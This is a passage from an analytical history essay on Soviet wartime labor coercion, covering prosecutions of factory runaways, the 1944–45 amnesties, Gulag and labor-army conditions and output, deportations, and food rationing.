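When an investigator came to Plant 24 to arrest a runaway called Vorobyov, the chief engineer told the head of the tool shop to hide Vorobyov in the factory yard. The engineer also had the timesheet altered to show that Vorobyov had left that day. At Plant 28, a former shop head from Nizhny Tagil who had himself run away wrote to his old subordinates urging them to follow, and 20 did. He and several other managers received camp sentences.

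Similar trials took place elsewhere. The head of personnel at an aluminum plant in Stalinsk, in the Kuzbass, got ten years for freeing or hiding about 100 deserters using false medical papers. Chairmen of village councils and collective farms also went to prison for sheltering people. The chairman of a farm in the Penza region had forced 23 of its members to leave their factory jobs by threatening to take away their household plots.

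Khlevniuk points out that a runaway might still be working for the war. Sokolov notes that many people convicted as deserters had jobs, but not where the state had assigned them. A turner who left Nizhny Tagil for Moscow may even have put his skills to better use, although managers were competing on behalf of their own plants and could not have known that.

### Who left and why

Most of those the tribunals convicted were young. In January 1942, 125 of the 165 people convicted of deserting war plants in Stalingrad were workers aged 17 or younger. In the Sverdlovsk and Molotov regions, 74 percent were under 20. In the Novosibirsk region in 1943, people under 25 made up 70 to 75 percent of those convicted, and women 55 to 60 percent. This is partly because so many of the workers were young. By 1944, workers under 20 made up almost 75 percent of the industrial workforce in the Vladimir region,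 east of Moscow, according to *Labor discipline violations during the Great Patriotic War* (Tryakhov, 2022). But probably few regions had so young a workforce, and the Stalingrad figure is hard to explain unless teenagers had a particular reason to leave.

In Kovrov, an arms-making town, Tryakhov (2020) found that most of the workers who broke the rules had come from trade schools or orphanages within the past year. They were in the lowest pay grades, and sometimes the plant did not pay them on time. Older workers were more likely to have a family and a home in the town.

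Housing was often dreadful. In the summer of 1944 Combine 179 housed 7,367 people, 40 percent of its workers, in 89 dormitories. Only four of these were in stone buildings; the rest were barracks, dugouts and tents, and some rooms held 50 to 100 people. Another 1,664 workers lived in the attics of apartment houses. In 1943, 4,748 people, about a fifth of the combine's workforce, had left without permission.

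Some workers were prosecuted after shop heads made unreasonable decisions. Linyucheva, who operated a milling machine in Kovrov, asked for time off to visit her sick mother, offering to combine it with her day off and make up the time later. Her shop head refused, she went anyway, and a court sentenced her to five months of corrective labor with a 25 percent loss of pay. Another shop head at Kovrov sent young women without shoes to cut firewood in the forest and started court proceedings against those who refused.

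The director of the Kovrov plant also complained that workers drank salt water or injured themselves to get three days off. Memoirs from the region mention workers who ran away from their factories to join the army at the front because it fed people better. This suggests that conditions in some plants were bad enough for workers to risk both a tribunal and combat to escape them, a choice poorly explained by fear of death or hardship or by a lack of patriotism.

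Prosecutors understood that poor conditions drove workers to leave. The Vladimir city prosecutor told party officials about ten workers whom the police had caught after they fled a tractor plant construction site. Managers had been moving them from place to place without pay, and they had no shoes or clothes. He presented the case as an example of how managers treated workers, although the law required him to treat the ten as offenders.

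### The retreat of 1944 and the amnesty of 1945

In April 1943 Viktor Bochkov, then chief prosecutor, proposed that plant directors should punish absence themselves. Courts had by then convicted more than five million people under the two decrees, including 40.7 percent of the workers at one ammunition plant in less than 15 months. Bochkov warned that criminal records were becoming ordinary, and said that cutting absentees' bread worked far better than sending them to court. The government did not adopt his plan.

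New rules issued on 29 June 1944 changed how the December decree worked. They ended tribunal trials in absentia, so a case could proceed only once the police had found the accused, and required investigators to look into each case within three days. Managers and farm chairmen who sheltered runaways faced harsher penalties. The police responded with new raids and in two months found 5,877 deserters in the Novosibirsk region, about 50 percent more than in the whole first half of the year. Papkov reports that workers nevertheless kept leaving at much the same rate, and local party officials began to question the decree.

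The government then tried leniency. In November 1944 it secretly dropped the cases against 900 deserters caught by police in the Novosibirsk region, and sent them back to war plants after they signed a warning about running away again. A decree of 30 December promised to pardon any runaway from the war plants who returned by 15 February 1945. Molotov had told Stalin that about 200,000 people convicted in their absence were still at large. The state had little to lose from the pardon, since it had failed to find these people anyway, and some of them might return to work.

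A wider amnesty followed on 7 July 1945, after victory. It covered 1,818,516 people, including 841,125 serving sentences of corrective labor. The camps and colonies released 620,753 prisoners, 38 percent of whom had broken labor laws. By far the largest group, 221,719 people, had been imprisoned under the December decree. There could not have been so many of these prisoners if the decree had gone largely unenforced.

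Prosecutions continued after the amnesty, and courts convicted another 485,546 people of absence in the second half of 1945. The December decree remained in force until May 1948, and leaving a job without permission stayed a crime until 1956.

### How far the penalties deterred people

Most of the recent historians of the labor decrees stress that the decrees worked badly. In *Soviet Labour Law during the Second World War* (2011), Kragh concludes that enforcement was a priority for the leadership but weak in practice. Khlevniuk, whom Khatanzeiskaia quotes, writes that people ignored the decrees at least as widely as the state enforced them. Goldman and Filtzer describe the laws as "more repressive on paper than in practice", though they grant, in a passage that Fitzpatrick quotes in Australian Book Review, that discipline and repression "certainly played a role". Kodintsev is the bluntest,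 calling the December decree a complete failure that claimed many victims and achieved none of its stated aims in his survey of the literature, *Историография трудовых преступлений в СССР в 1930–1950-е годы* (2022).

Haynes objects to such judgments using Goldman and Filtzer's own statistics. He cites 9.8 million convictions between 1940 and 1945, equal to a third of the urban workforce, and 385,000 labor deserters who went to the camps, and asks whether that was really a small number.

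The figure for the camps is believable because it equals about 43 percent of the justice ministry's count of convictions under the December decree, close to the 44 percent whom the authorities caught in Shkiryatov's sample. The claim that a third of workers were convicted needs more care. It appears to come from dividing convictions over six years by the 1940 workforce of about 31 million. Khlevniuk gets about a quarter by counting only wartime convictions. Papkov notes that courts convicted many workers two or three times, and millions of people joined or left the workforce over the period. The share of workers ever convicted must therefore have been lower than a third, perhaps much lower, although in some plants it was higher.

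Haynes measures how much coercion the state used, while the others measure whether it kept workers in place. Neither measure shows how many people stayed at work out of fear, because each conviction records someone the threat did not deter. Convictions could be few even if the law frightened nobody, provided the police did little to enforce it, and could still reach a million if it frightened nearly everyone.

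Turnover figures are more useful. In iron and steel, the share of workers leaving each month fell from 6.6 percent just before the June 1940 decree to 1.9 percent at the end of the year. Sokolov concludes that the harsh measures reduced turnover as intended. But most of the fall could have come from the decree's abolition of dismissal for absence, which had accounted for 4.2 percent a month. Without these dismissals, the fall is only from 2.4 to 1.9 percent. Some of the dismissed workers had surely missed work on purpose to get out of their jobs, so ending dismissals kept people in place, but part of this effect did not depend on fear of prison.

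Combine 179 lost a fifth of its workforce in 1943, not counting people who left legally. That is about 1.7 percent a month, no more than the steel industry was losing in peacetime under the June decree, though the two figures come from different industries. Still, four-fifths of the workers stayed through a year in dugouts and overcrowded barracks, when one might have expected far more to leave. Some must have stayed because they feared the tribunal. Others stayed because the plant fed them, because they had nowhere to go, or because they wanted to win the war, but nobody recorded how many stayed for each reason.

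The evidence that penalties deterred absence is weaker. The penalty was usually a fine, and workers who had already paid it kept missing shifts. In the ammunition plants, absences exceeded 12 percent in mid-1943, three years after the June decree. Some of these workers were too ill or hungry to come to work, and cutting their wages would not have changed that.

Papkov concludes that the tribunals brought no economic benefit, but also that the Stalinist system could not have kept production going without mass compulsion. Both claims can be true only if production depended mainly on other kinds of compulsion, or if the threat of a tribunal mattered more than the sentences it imposed.

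The closest thing to a test of whether the long sentences kept people at work came in 1948, when the government repealed the December decree and the penalty for leaving a war plant fell from at least five years to at most four months. Convictions do not show the surge in departures one would expect if the long sentences had kept many people in place. Courts convicted between 247,000 and 268,000 people of leaving their jobs in 1947, under both decrees, depending on the count, and 267,869 in 1949, when only the June decree remained. The backlog of cases that courts had suspended because the police could not find the runaway also grew more slowly after 1948. Rationing had ended in December 1947, though, so fewer people may have needed to run away. Still, at least in peacetime, the threat of five years in a camp seems to have deterred workers little more than the threat of a few months in prison.

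## Prisoners and deported peoples as labor

The labor decrees applied to nominally free workers with ordinary employers. The NKVD also directly controlled several million people, including prisoners, exiles, conscripts of suspect nationality and, later in the war, captured soldiers. *The categories of forced labor in the Urals during WWII* (Depretto 2013) reports that these groups made up about 30 percent of workers in the Urals in 1943–44. The share was probably lower nationwide, because the Urals had so many camps and places of exile.

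### Who the unfree workers were

The Gulag was the NKVD's system of labor camps and labor colonies. Camps held people sentenced to more than three years, and colonies held those sentenced to one to three years (Steven Barnes, *All for the Front, All for Victory!*, 2000). Both mixed ordinary criminals with political prisoners.

Special settlers were people the state had exiled in groups, usually with their families, to districts they could not leave. At the start of the war most were "kulaks", peasants the government had driven from their villages when it set up the collective farms. By January 1945 there were 2.1 million special settlers, about 70 percent of them exiled because of their nationality.

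"Labor army" was the common name for militarized work units of conscripted civilians, above all deported Soviet Germans. No court had convicted them. Recruiting offices called them up as if for military service, but many lived under camp rules. Viktor Krieger (2006), in *Patriots or Traitors?*, describes their status as a mixture of camp inmate, construction worker and soldier, in which the camp inmate predominated. The name also covered Central Asian conscripts.

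Prisoners of war came under a separate NKVD administration. The Soviet Union had not signed the Geneva Convention of 1929, but on 1 July 1941 it issued similar, shorter rules of its own.

| | Legal status | Guard | Pay | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp and colony prisoners | Sentenced by a court or an NKVD board | Armed guards and barbed wire | Little or none | Free, with more for higher output |
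| Special settlers | Exiled as a group, without trial | Usually none, but they had to report to a local NKVD office | Normal wages, less 5 percent for the NKVD until September 1944 | Bought, as other workers did |
| German labor army conscripts | Called up by nationality, without trial | Armed guards and fences in NKVD camps, often less at civilian plants | Wages that depended on output | Gulag rations in NKVD camps, which they had to pay for |
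| Prisoners of war | Captured soldiers | Guarded camps | Less than free workers | Slightly more than camp prisoners, depending on output |

Depretto finds that German conscripts at the Chelyabinsk camp in the Urals lived much as the prisoners did. The main differences were that the conscripts could have visitors and parcels but had to buy the bread and soap that prisoners got free. The average prisoner's ration had fallen to 2,125 calories a day, well below the 3,000 that Soviet officials thought a manual worker needed.

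Special settlers had the fewest guards but hardly ever ran away. Officials recorded 1,188 escapes nationwide in 1942, about one for every 770 former kulaks in exile. Military tribunals convicted more than 120,000 people of deserting war industry that year. Most settlers had their families with them, unlike many of the young workers who fled the factories. Settlers also had no passports, so a runaway needed forged papers. These explanations are simpler than that of Viktor Nasedkin, the head of the Gulag, who credited the NKVD's informers.

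### Hiring out and the loss of able-bodied prisoners

The Gulag ran its own mines, logging sites, farms and workshops, and it also hired prisoners out to other ministries. By 1944 it was hiring out more than 900,000, probably about three-quarters of those it then held. In the Molotov region, 64 percent of colony prisoners were already hired out at the start of 1943. Camps signed contracts to supply workers to plants, which gave the camps income and the plants laborers who could not quit. When the NKVD copied the system for prisoners of war, the plants had to provide their shelter and basic necessities. Galina Ivanova, a historian of the Gulag whom Barnes cites, found that the Gulag could not make a profit even by hiring out prisoners.

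Many of the hired-out prisoners worked directly for the war effort. Wilson Bell's *Stalin's Gulag at War* (2019) describes prisoners in western Siberia who sewed army uniforms, made artillery shells, and built and worked in major defense factories. Bell also finds that the leadership never made these camps a priority, even though many relocated factories were nearby.

As the German army advanced at the start of the war, the NKVD evacuated 27 camps and 210 colonies with 750,000 prisoners, a third of the total. Factory machinery went east by rail, but prisoners had to walk, some for up to a thousand kilometers.

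The number of prisoners in camps and colonies fell from 2.3 million at the start of the war to 1.2 million in July 1944. The state released more than a million to join the army and another 552,000 because they were elderly, disabled or pregnant. Together, releases and deaths removed about as many people as the camps had held when the war began, so the camps must have taken in well over a million new prisoners in three years, including workers sentenced for desertion.

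The army took mostly young, healthy men and refused those convicted of "counterrevolutionary" crimes. As a result, the share of prisoners fit for heavy labor dropped from 35.6 to 19.2 percent, while the share of women rose from 7 to 26 percent. The leadership evidently considered able-bodied prisoners convicted of ordinary crimes more useful as soldiers than as laborers. But in 1943 and 1944 it forbade prisoners already working in defense plants to leave their workplaces until the end of the war, even if they had served their sentences.

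### Deaths that the camps did not record

One in four prisoners in the camps and colonies died in 1942, and just over one in five died in 1943. In the worst months of mid-1942, they were dying at an annual rate of almost 35 percent. Gulag officials recorded 822,418 deaths from 1941 through 1944, which Barnes thinks is probably too low.

Camp records understate deaths partly because camps released prisoners who were about to die. *'Factory of invalids'* (Nakonechnyi, 2020), a thesis on medical release from the Gulag, traces what happened to them. Camp doctors certified a prisoner as an invalid, and a court approved the release. Some of these people died in the camp before release, others on the way home, and others soon after they arrived. The doctors kept these deaths out of the camp's records, which improved its figures and lowered the risk of prosecution. Prosecutors were supposed to inspect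 the camps, but they often helped to hide the deaths.

Nakonechnyi counts about a million medical releases between 1930 and 1955, and estimates that 800,000 to 850,000 of those released died as a result of their imprisonment. This would raise the Gulag's death toll for the period from 1.7 million to about 2.5 million. Golfo Alexopoulos, another historian of the Gulag, had earlier estimated six million deaths. Nakonechnyi considers this too high because some released invalids survived, others had faked their illness, and the number of releases fell sharply after the war.

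Early releases came in waves during crises. The war was one of the worst, with three release campaigns between November 1941 and August 1945. The 552,000 people released early included pregnant women and the elderly, so not all of them were dying. But if only half died soon afterwards, the Gulag's wartime death toll would be about 1.1 million. The official count also leaves out people who died in the labor army and in special settlements.

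### What the prisoners produced

In a report on the first three years of the war, Nasedkin listed 35.8 million hand grenades, 9.2 million anti-personnel mines and 100,000 aerial bombs among the Gulag's products. Barnes adds 25.5 million 82- and 120-millimeter "mortars" from the same report. These must be mortar rounds, because the whole Soviet Union made only a few hundred thousand mortars during the war.

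Nasedkin valued the output of Gulag industries over the three years at 10.67 billion rubles, or 3.56 billion a year. Barnes calculates that this was 1.9 percent of average gross national product for 1941–43. Prisoners made up about 3 percent of the civilian workforce, so each seems to have produced only about two-thirds as much as the average worker. However, Barnes's yearly figures for the prisoners' share of the workforce in 1941–43 average 3.4 percent, which would lower the ratio to a little over half. In 1941 the head of the Gulag admitted that a typical prisoner produced half as much as a free worker in the same job.

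The close match is probably a coincidence, because the workforce and output figures may not cover the same prisoners. Barnes counts hired-out prisoners among the workers, but the shells they made in another ministry's plant would normally count as that ministry's output. The Gulag's total may or may not include the fees for their labor. If half the prisoners were hired out and the total excludes what they made, the other half, 1.7 percent of the workforce, would have produced 1.9 percent of GNP. That would mean starving prisoners outproduced the average Soviet worker, which is hard to believe.

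Different prices could explain some of this. Nasedkin used the prices at which the Gulag delivered its goods, while Barnes's GNP figure, which works out at about 187 billion rubles a year, is probably in constant prewar prices. GNP also counts only the value that each producer adds. If Nasedkin's total included the cost of the metal and cloth that the Gulag bought, it would make prisoners look more productive than they were. But a total for "industries" may leave out the railways and factories that prisoners built. The comparison with the average worker also favors the Gulag, because that average includes millions of peasants who had few machines and produced little.

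If prisoners were 3.4 percent of the civilian workforce and each produced 50 to 100 percent as much as the average worker, they contributed roughly 1.7 to 3.4 percent of national output, wherever they worked. Losing that much output would have had a noticeable effect on the economy but would not have made it collapse.

Prisoners mattered more for particular goods. Depretto reports that the camps made 10 to 15 percent of Soviet ammunition, along with 22 million uniforms, and calls this an undeniable contribution to victory. The ammunition share would mean less if it counts items rather than value, since a hand grenade would then count as much as a heavy shell. Barnes concludes that if production won the war, it did so "despite and not because of the Gulag". That is a fair judgment of the Gulag as a way to use two million people, but soldiers still used the mortar rounds its prisoners made.

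### The deportation of the Soviet Germans

About 1.1 million ethnic Germans lived under Soviet control during the war. Many descended from colonists who settled on the Volga in the 18th century, and they had an autonomous republic there until 1941. On 26 August 1941 the party leadership and the government secretly ordered the Volga Germans deported to Siberia and Kazakhstan. A decree two days later justified the order by accusing them of hiding "thousands and tens of thousands" of spies and saboteurs. According to Krieger, the NKVD officer in charge reported on 9 September that four German agents were active in the area.

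By the end of the year the NKVD had moved 799,459 Germans east from the European part of the country, 444,115 of them from the Volga. They could take some food, clothes and bedding. In eleven southern districts of the republic alone, they left behind collective farms with 908,600 hectares of farmland, about 120,000 cattle and almost 20,000 horses. The government decided to send 44,744 Russian and Ukrainian families to take over the farms and houses, but resettlement was slow. At the beginning of 1945 the former German districts still had only 20 to 35 percent of their prewar population.

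The authorities also barred the deportees from cities and industrial areas, so people with professions ended up on farms. Of the 1,300 Germans fit for work in one district near Novosibirsk, 574 were trained specialists, including 47 doctors and 22 engineers. A professor of microbiology from Saratov University did simple farm work there.

### The labor army

The first conscripts were men from Ukraine and soldiers the Red Army had dismissed because they were German. The mass call-up began on 10 January 1942 with order 1123ss of the State Defense Committee (GKO), the body under Stalin that held supreme power during the war. The order called for 120,000 deported men aged 17 to 50 to serve until the end of the war. Some 45,000 would cut timber, 35,000 would build metallurgical plants in the Urals, and 40,000 would build railways.

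The men had to report by 30 January with winter clothes, bedding, a mug, a spoon and food for ten days. Many had lost most of their possessions a few months earlier. NKVD special boards could try those who failed to appear and, in the worst cases, sentence them to death.

Arkady German's history of the labor army, *Немецкая трудовая армия как исторический феномен советской экономики 1941–1946 годов*, describes the call-up in the Novosibirsk region, which had to send 15,300 men. Its recruiting offices summoned 16,748, of whom 16,120 came, but only 10,986 left for the camps. Another 2,389 were ill or had no warm clothes, and some had exemptions because farms, mines or logging enterprises could not replace them. The offices did not tell the men where they were going. Nationwide, the first call-up produced about 93,000 men, so the government looked for more.

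| Call-up | Who | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Men from Ukraine and soldiers | 20,800 at NKVD sites |
| January 1942 | Deported men aged 17–50 | about 93,000 |
| February 1942 | Men aged 17–50 who had not been deported | about 40,900 |
| June 1942 | Extra men for a railway on the Volga | about 4,500 |
| October 1942 | Men aged 15–55 | 70,800 |
| October 1942 | Women aged 16–45 | 52,700 |
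| 1943 | Men and women | more than 30,000 |

(The 1941 figure leaves out several thousand men who worked for other ministries.)

Arkady German puts the number of Germans called up for labor at more than 316,000, while Krieger gives at least 350,000. Both figures amount to more than a quarter of all the Germans under Soviet control, counting children and the elderly.

The October 1942 order exempted women only if they were pregnant or had a child under three, whereas the towns' labor draft exempted mothers of children under eight. German mothers had to leave older children with relatives or, if there were none, with a collective farm. Gateway to Russia's *The 'punished nation'* quotes Emertiana Frank, who was sent to a paper mill in the Urals and recalled children running after the cart and begging their mothers to take them along. Most of the women went to the oil industry, where they built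 roads and pipelines and cut timber.

Recruiting offices had almost run out of able-bodied Germans by then. Officials later found pregnant women, disabled people and 14-year-olds among those the offices had sent.

Conditions depended partly on the employer. The NKVD kept its conscripts behind wire, with armed guards and dogs, and marched them to work. Civilian ministries had the same instructions but often ignored them. Some coal mines in the Kuzbass had no fences, and one let more than 40 Germans live in private apartments. At most mines the men walked home from work without an escort. In April 1943 the coal ministry ordered the mines to build fences and post armed guards within days, but some still had not done so by the end of the year.

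NKVD camp officials recorded 12,047 deaths among German conscripts in 1942, or 10.3 percent of the conscripts registered there. That is well below the death rate for Gulag prisoners, but most of the conscripts had arrived in February or later. The camps also discharged 8,073 completely exhausted people, most of whom died afterwards, according to Krieger. The toll was higher at Viatlag, a logging camp west of the Urals. Of the 8,207 Germans who arrived there between February 1942 and July 1944, 17.4 percent died in the camp and another 19.3 percent were released with a "hopeless" diagnosis, according to *Russian-German Labor Army Mortality at Viatlag* (2012).

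Survivors were often too weak to work. At the NKVD's sites, the share of German conscripts who were ill, weak or disabled rose from 11.5 percent in July 1942 to 25.9 percent in January 1943. At Viatlag it reached 40.3 percent in December 1942, after work gangs had spent 20 hours or more at a stretch loading timber for defense plants.

Some conscripts still worked hard from conviction. Frank remembered that the women in her group believed their work was helping the front and hoped that victory would let them go home. Arkady German notes that conscripts met their work quotas more often than prisoners on the same site. At the Chelyabinsk steelworks, 24.5 percent of conscripts reached double the quota, compared with 17 percent of prisoners. Camp officials had strong reasons to inflate such results, but the same reasons applied to both groups.

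### The Chelyabinsk steelworks

The largest group of labor army conscripts built a steelworks on the edge of Chelyabinsk. The Soviet Union had lost many of its steel plants to the German advance just as it needed more high-quality steel. The NKVD took on the project because no other ministry had experience using so many manual laborers on one site. Krieger (2006) recounts in *Tscheljabmetallurgstroj des NKWD der UdSSR* that the NKVD had planned to use prisoners and free workers, but prisoners were leaving for the army. By the end of March 1942 there were 13,135 Germans on the site, and their number doubled by the end of the year.

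Rudolf Romberg arrived on 18 March. His unit lived in 14 barracks, each a roofed pit with bunks for 180 men. Snow lay under the bunks along the walls, and for about two months the men had nowhere to wash. They worked 12 hours a day, digging the foundations of a rolling mill out of frozen ground with crowbars, picks and sledgehammers. Men who met the quota got 600 grams of bread, three helpings of thin soup and a little porridge, while those who fell short got soup and 400 grams of bread. Romberg recalled that by September most of the men could barely move, and that then "the great dying began".

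The camp recorded 2,727 deaths among the conscripts in 1942, 840 of them in December. At December's rate, more than a third of the workforce would have died within a year. In January 1943, 29 percent were in sick barracks and 5.5 percent were invalids. The NKVD arrested 1,403 Germans on the site in 1942 on charges that included attempted escape, sabotage and deliberately losing weight.

The managers began to pay more attention to the workers' health and offer extra food only after the site had completed less than half of its plan for the first quarter of 1943. At the same time, they stepped up the terror. They brought in more prisoners and Central Asian conscripts to replace the Germans who had died or become too weak to work.

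The plant produced its first steel on 19 April 1943. Arkady German writes that the conscripts built its first electric furnaces in record time and met the deadline, but he gives that deadline as the last quarter of 1942. The furnaces therefore seem to have been several months late, although this was still quick for a site with so few machines.

In 1943 and 1944 the plant made 2.3 percent of Soviet pig iron and 0.7 percent of Soviet steel. Krieger doubts that this output justified the deaths, and argues that the Germans, many of them experienced farmers, would have been far more useful in agriculture. The percentages probably understate the plant's value to the war, because its electric furnaces made higher-quality steel than most of the industry did. But the plant made its first steel after the worst crisis of the war had passed, and was not complete until the end of 1944. Krieger's point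 about farming is persuasive, since food was also desperately short.

### Prisoners of war

Prisoners of war came too late to help in the worst years, because the Red Army held few of them until the German surrender at Stalingrad in early 1943. Barnes counts 1.1 million in Soviet camps at the end of 1944, while Depretto gives about 700,000 for the start of 1945 and more than two million by early May. Many were sick or starving when the Red Army captured them.

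The Sverdlovsk region held more prisoners of war than any other part of the Urals, 82,300 in 1945. Only 57 percent of prisoners of war in the region were fit for work. They felled trees, dug peat, and worked in mines and on building sites, often for 10 to 12 hours a day. In 1945 prisoners of war and interned civilians made up about 6 percent of the region's workers in industry, construction and the local economy. They produced little because they had so little to eat, and none of the region's camps covered its costs. Officially, 356,687 German prisoners of war died, or 15 percent, but the historian Andreas Hilger thinks the true rate may have been as high as 30 percent.

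### Where unfree labor was hard to replace

The NKVD could quickly send people to places where few would have gone by choice. At the start of 1945, almost half of its German conscripts were on industrial building sites and a third were in logging camps, mostly in the Urals, Siberia and the far north. According to Barnes, the Gulag could move its workers more easily than civilian industry could, and it quickly set up new camps at the sites of relocated factories. Depretto writes that plant managers valued prisoners of war mainly because they could be transferred quickly between sites.

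Unfree labor was hardest to replace where the work was heavy, far from any town, and needed at once. The ordinary labor draft lost many of the people it sent far from home, so a remote logging site that relied on drafted villagers might have lost much of its workforce before the winter was over. The alternative was to attract workers with good food, housing and wages, which the country did not have in 1942.

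Prisoners and deportees did much of their work in accessible places or in jobs that free workers also did. Chelyabinsk was a large industrial city on a main railway. Prisoners who sewed uniforms or packed shells did jobs that free women and teenagers were doing elsewhere. By Arkady German's figures, conscripted Soviet Germans made up 6.6 percent of workers in coal mining, 10.7 percent in oil extraction and less than 2 percent in munitions. He concludes that the economy had no acute need to hold them as prisoners. The state could have drafted them for the same jobs under the rules that applied to everyone else.

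### The labor that guarding and deportation cost

The Gulag had 135,000 armed guards at the start of the war, about one for every 17 prisoners. If each prisoner did half a free worker's job, 17 prisoners did the work of eight or nine free workers, so guarding them took fairly little labor by comparison. The army took 93,500 of the guards, and the NKVD replaced them with older men who worked up to 15 hours a day. The Gulag also needed clerks, informers and couriers. In 1940 the NKVD sent more than 25 million secret packets, each requiring special handling.

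The larger loss was the work that healthy, free people might have done in the prisoners' place. Seventeen such people could have done about twice as much as the 17 prisoners, and the guard could have worked too. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the state would have had to lock up some violent criminals anyway, and a lack of machines explains part of the gap in output. But deaths added to the loss, because a worker who died of hunger after six months on a building site could not be replaced once the labor draft had run out of people.

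Guarding the German conscripts probably achieved little. The coal mines that let them walk home alone kept producing coal. In late 1943 and early 1944, several civilian ministries allowed their sites to replace armed guards with gatekeepers, let conscripts out with a pass, and let local people in to sell milk and vegetables. The ministries presumably did not expect the conscripts to run away or stop working. The NKVD kept armed guards at its own sites until January 1946.

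Even poor work by prisoners of war was a gain, because the Soviet Union had to hold and feed them whether they worked or not. Deporting the Germans of Ukraine may also have kept some workers out of enemy hands, though the German army advanced too fast for the NKVD to reach many of them.

The deportation of the Volga Germans almost certainly deprived the war economy of more labor than it supplied. The German army never reached their republic, so its farmers could have kept growing food throughout the war. The state instead used trains to move them, left their fields half-empty, and then worked many of them to death on building sites. It also wasted the skills of those who survived. By January 1944, 69 percent of the tractor drivers, combine operators and truck drivers among the NKVD's German conscripts were doing unskilled work, at a time when farms badly needed them.

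In 1943 and 1944, as the German army retreated, the state deported more than 600,000 people from the North Caucasus, 225,000 from Crimea and over 90,000 Kalmyks from the steppe west of the Volga. Barnes notes that it diverted large numbers of armed men to carry out the deportations. Most of the deportees were already living and working on Soviet territory, so the operations moved workers without adding any. Among those moved were 22 farm-machinery operators from Crimea, who were working in forestry in the Sverdlovsk region in November 1944.

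## How food was rationed and used to make people work

Soviet townspeople lived mainly on food the state sold them on ration cards, and their jobs determined how much they could buy. They went hungry because the country had lost much of its best farmland and fed the army first. There would have been a shortage anyway, but the state's use of their hunger to make them work was coercion.

### Who had a ration card

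The government introduced rationing in Moscow, Leningrad and their suburbs on 18 July 1941, less than four weeks after the invasion. By 10 November it covered practically every town (Orlov 2010, *Карточное снабжение в 1941-1943 гг*). Everyone in these towns could get bread and sugar on a card, but the whole population had cards for meat, fish, fats and groats in only about 40 major centers. Most other towns got whatever amounts of these foods stocks allowed, and shops received only what was left after canteens had been supplied.

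A ration card gave its holder the right to buy food at prewar prices. Rationed food was cheap and almost everything else was scarce, so Orlov considers a person's ration category a better guide to living standards than wages. Rationing also covered people in the countryside who worked in major industries or as teachers and doctors. By 1945 it covered 80.6 million people, according to Zubkova, a historian of postwar Soviet society.

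Collective farmers had no ration cards. They had to live on what they grew on their household plots and whatever the farm had left to share out after its deliveries to the state. Rationing distributed the food the state took from farms, so giving farmers cards would have meant handing some of it back. The state took so much of the poor 1942 harvest that many farms had little left.

The table shows daily bread norms in grams. Thompson, a diplomat at the US embassy, reported the norms for 1942 in a telegram from Moscow. *Soviet Russia*, a chapter in a 1945 review of the world grain situation, gives the later figures in ounces per week.

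| | February 1942 | February 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual workers | 600, or 800 in defense industries | 650–750 |
| Office staff | 500 | 450–550 |
| Adult dependants | 400 | 300 |
| Children under 12 | 400 | 300 |

The 1944 norms probably applied to Moscow, since Orlov gives 450 grams for office staff there from November 1943. Elsewhere, the basic norm for office staff fell to 400 grams. These cuts followed a mediocre harvest and came as the army was retaking regions with millions of hungry people. Dependants and children, who already got less bread than manual workers, lost a quarter of it, a larger share than the workers lost.

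### The calories in two rations

The defense worker's card also covered monthly amounts of other foods, which Thompson lists. The calorie values below are ordinary modern ones, except that bread is counted at 2 calories per gram because wartime bread was often wet.

| Food | Defense worker's ration | Calories a day |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | 800 g a day | 1,600 |
| Groats | 2 kg a month | 225 |
| Vegetable oil | 0.5 kg a month | 150 |
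| Potatoes | 5 kg a month | 135 |
| Meat | 2.2 kg a month | 110 |
| Butter | 0.3 kg a month | 75 |
| Sweets | 0.5 kg a month | 65 |
| Sugar | 0.4 kg a month | 55 |
| All | | about 2,400 |

A dependant got half as much bread as a defense worker and roughly a quarter of the other foods, about 1,000 calories in all. A wartime cover story in TIME put the daily needs of an active man at 3,000 to 4,000 calories and those of a sedentary woman at 2,500. By that standard, the defense worker's card covered 60 to 80 percent of his needs and a dependent woman's card 40 percent of hers. If the bread was as dry as modern rye bread, the totals rise to about 2,800 calories for the defense worker and 1,200 for the dependant.

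Few people received all of this. Thompson reported that in January 1942 shops issued only about half of the foods other than bread, and that people in the lower ration categories fared worst. He expected many items to be unobtainable in February. With their bread and half of the other foods, the defense worker would have had 2,000 calories and the dependant 900. On bread alone, they would have had 1,600 and 800.

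Families also shared their rations. Raisa Smelaya, the 14-year-old foundry worker in Kazakhstan, got a kilogram of bread a day while her mother got 300 grams. In the interview that Goldman and Filtzer quote, she remembers the bread as black, damp and hard as stone. Her mother fetched thin soup from the plant and added water to make it feed them both. If they shared the bread equally, each got about 1,300 calories from it. A threat to a worker's ration could therefore affect a whole family.

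### Lost farmland, the army and Allied food

Goldman (2015), in *Hunger and War*, a collection she edited with Filtzer, reports that between 1940 and 1942 the area sown with grain fell by 39 percent and grain consumption fell by more than half. The population to be fed also shrank, but by less. The army also had priority over civilians. Orlov reports that in 1942 central stocks for sale to the public were 57 percent of their 1940 level for flour, 50 percent for meat, 32 percent for groats and 15 percent for sugar.

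The government gave arms production priority over food processing as well. It moved many food factories east and then handed their machinery to the defense industry. The last plant able to press cooking oil from Central Asian cotton seeds was in Chimkent, Kazakhstan. Officials transferred it to the rubber ministry and reversed the decision only after the head of the food ministry protested.

Lend-Lease, the American program of aid to allies, did little to relieve the shortage of bread. *Soviet Russia* estimates that grain from the Allies amounted to 1 or 2 percent of the domestic grain supply in the year after the 1943 harvest. Shipments of fat were more important. By March 1944 the United States had shipped about 690,000 tons of lard, other fats and butter, most of it apparently after 1 August 1943. That was enough to give every Soviet soldier more than 1,000 calories a day for a year.

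Allied grain and fats probably provided about 4 to 6 percent of the calories that people on Soviet-held land needed in 1943–44. This rough calculation assumes 2,500 calories per person a day and leaves out Allied meat and sugar. Most of the imported food went to the army and a few privileged groups, but it must have let civilians keep some Soviet food that the army would otherwise have taken. Much of it came too late to help the workers who rebuilt the arms industry in 1942.

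### Canteens, gardens, markets and theft

In February 1942 the government told plants to set up workers' supply departments. About 2,000 were operating that year, and they took over shops, canteens and more than 550 farms. A worker's food and job now often depended on the same managers. Canteens served some 16 billion meals in 1943, according to Haynes, or about 44 million a day.

Many canteen meals came out of a worker's ration. The staff cut coupons from the worker's card to match the ingredients in the meal. Ivan Bednov, who worked at an ammunition plant in Chelyabinsk, complained in March 1943 that the canteen took coupons for groats but served cabbage or stewed turnips. A worker who gave up the coupons for 100 grams of groats lost about 340 calories and might have got 50 from the vegetables.

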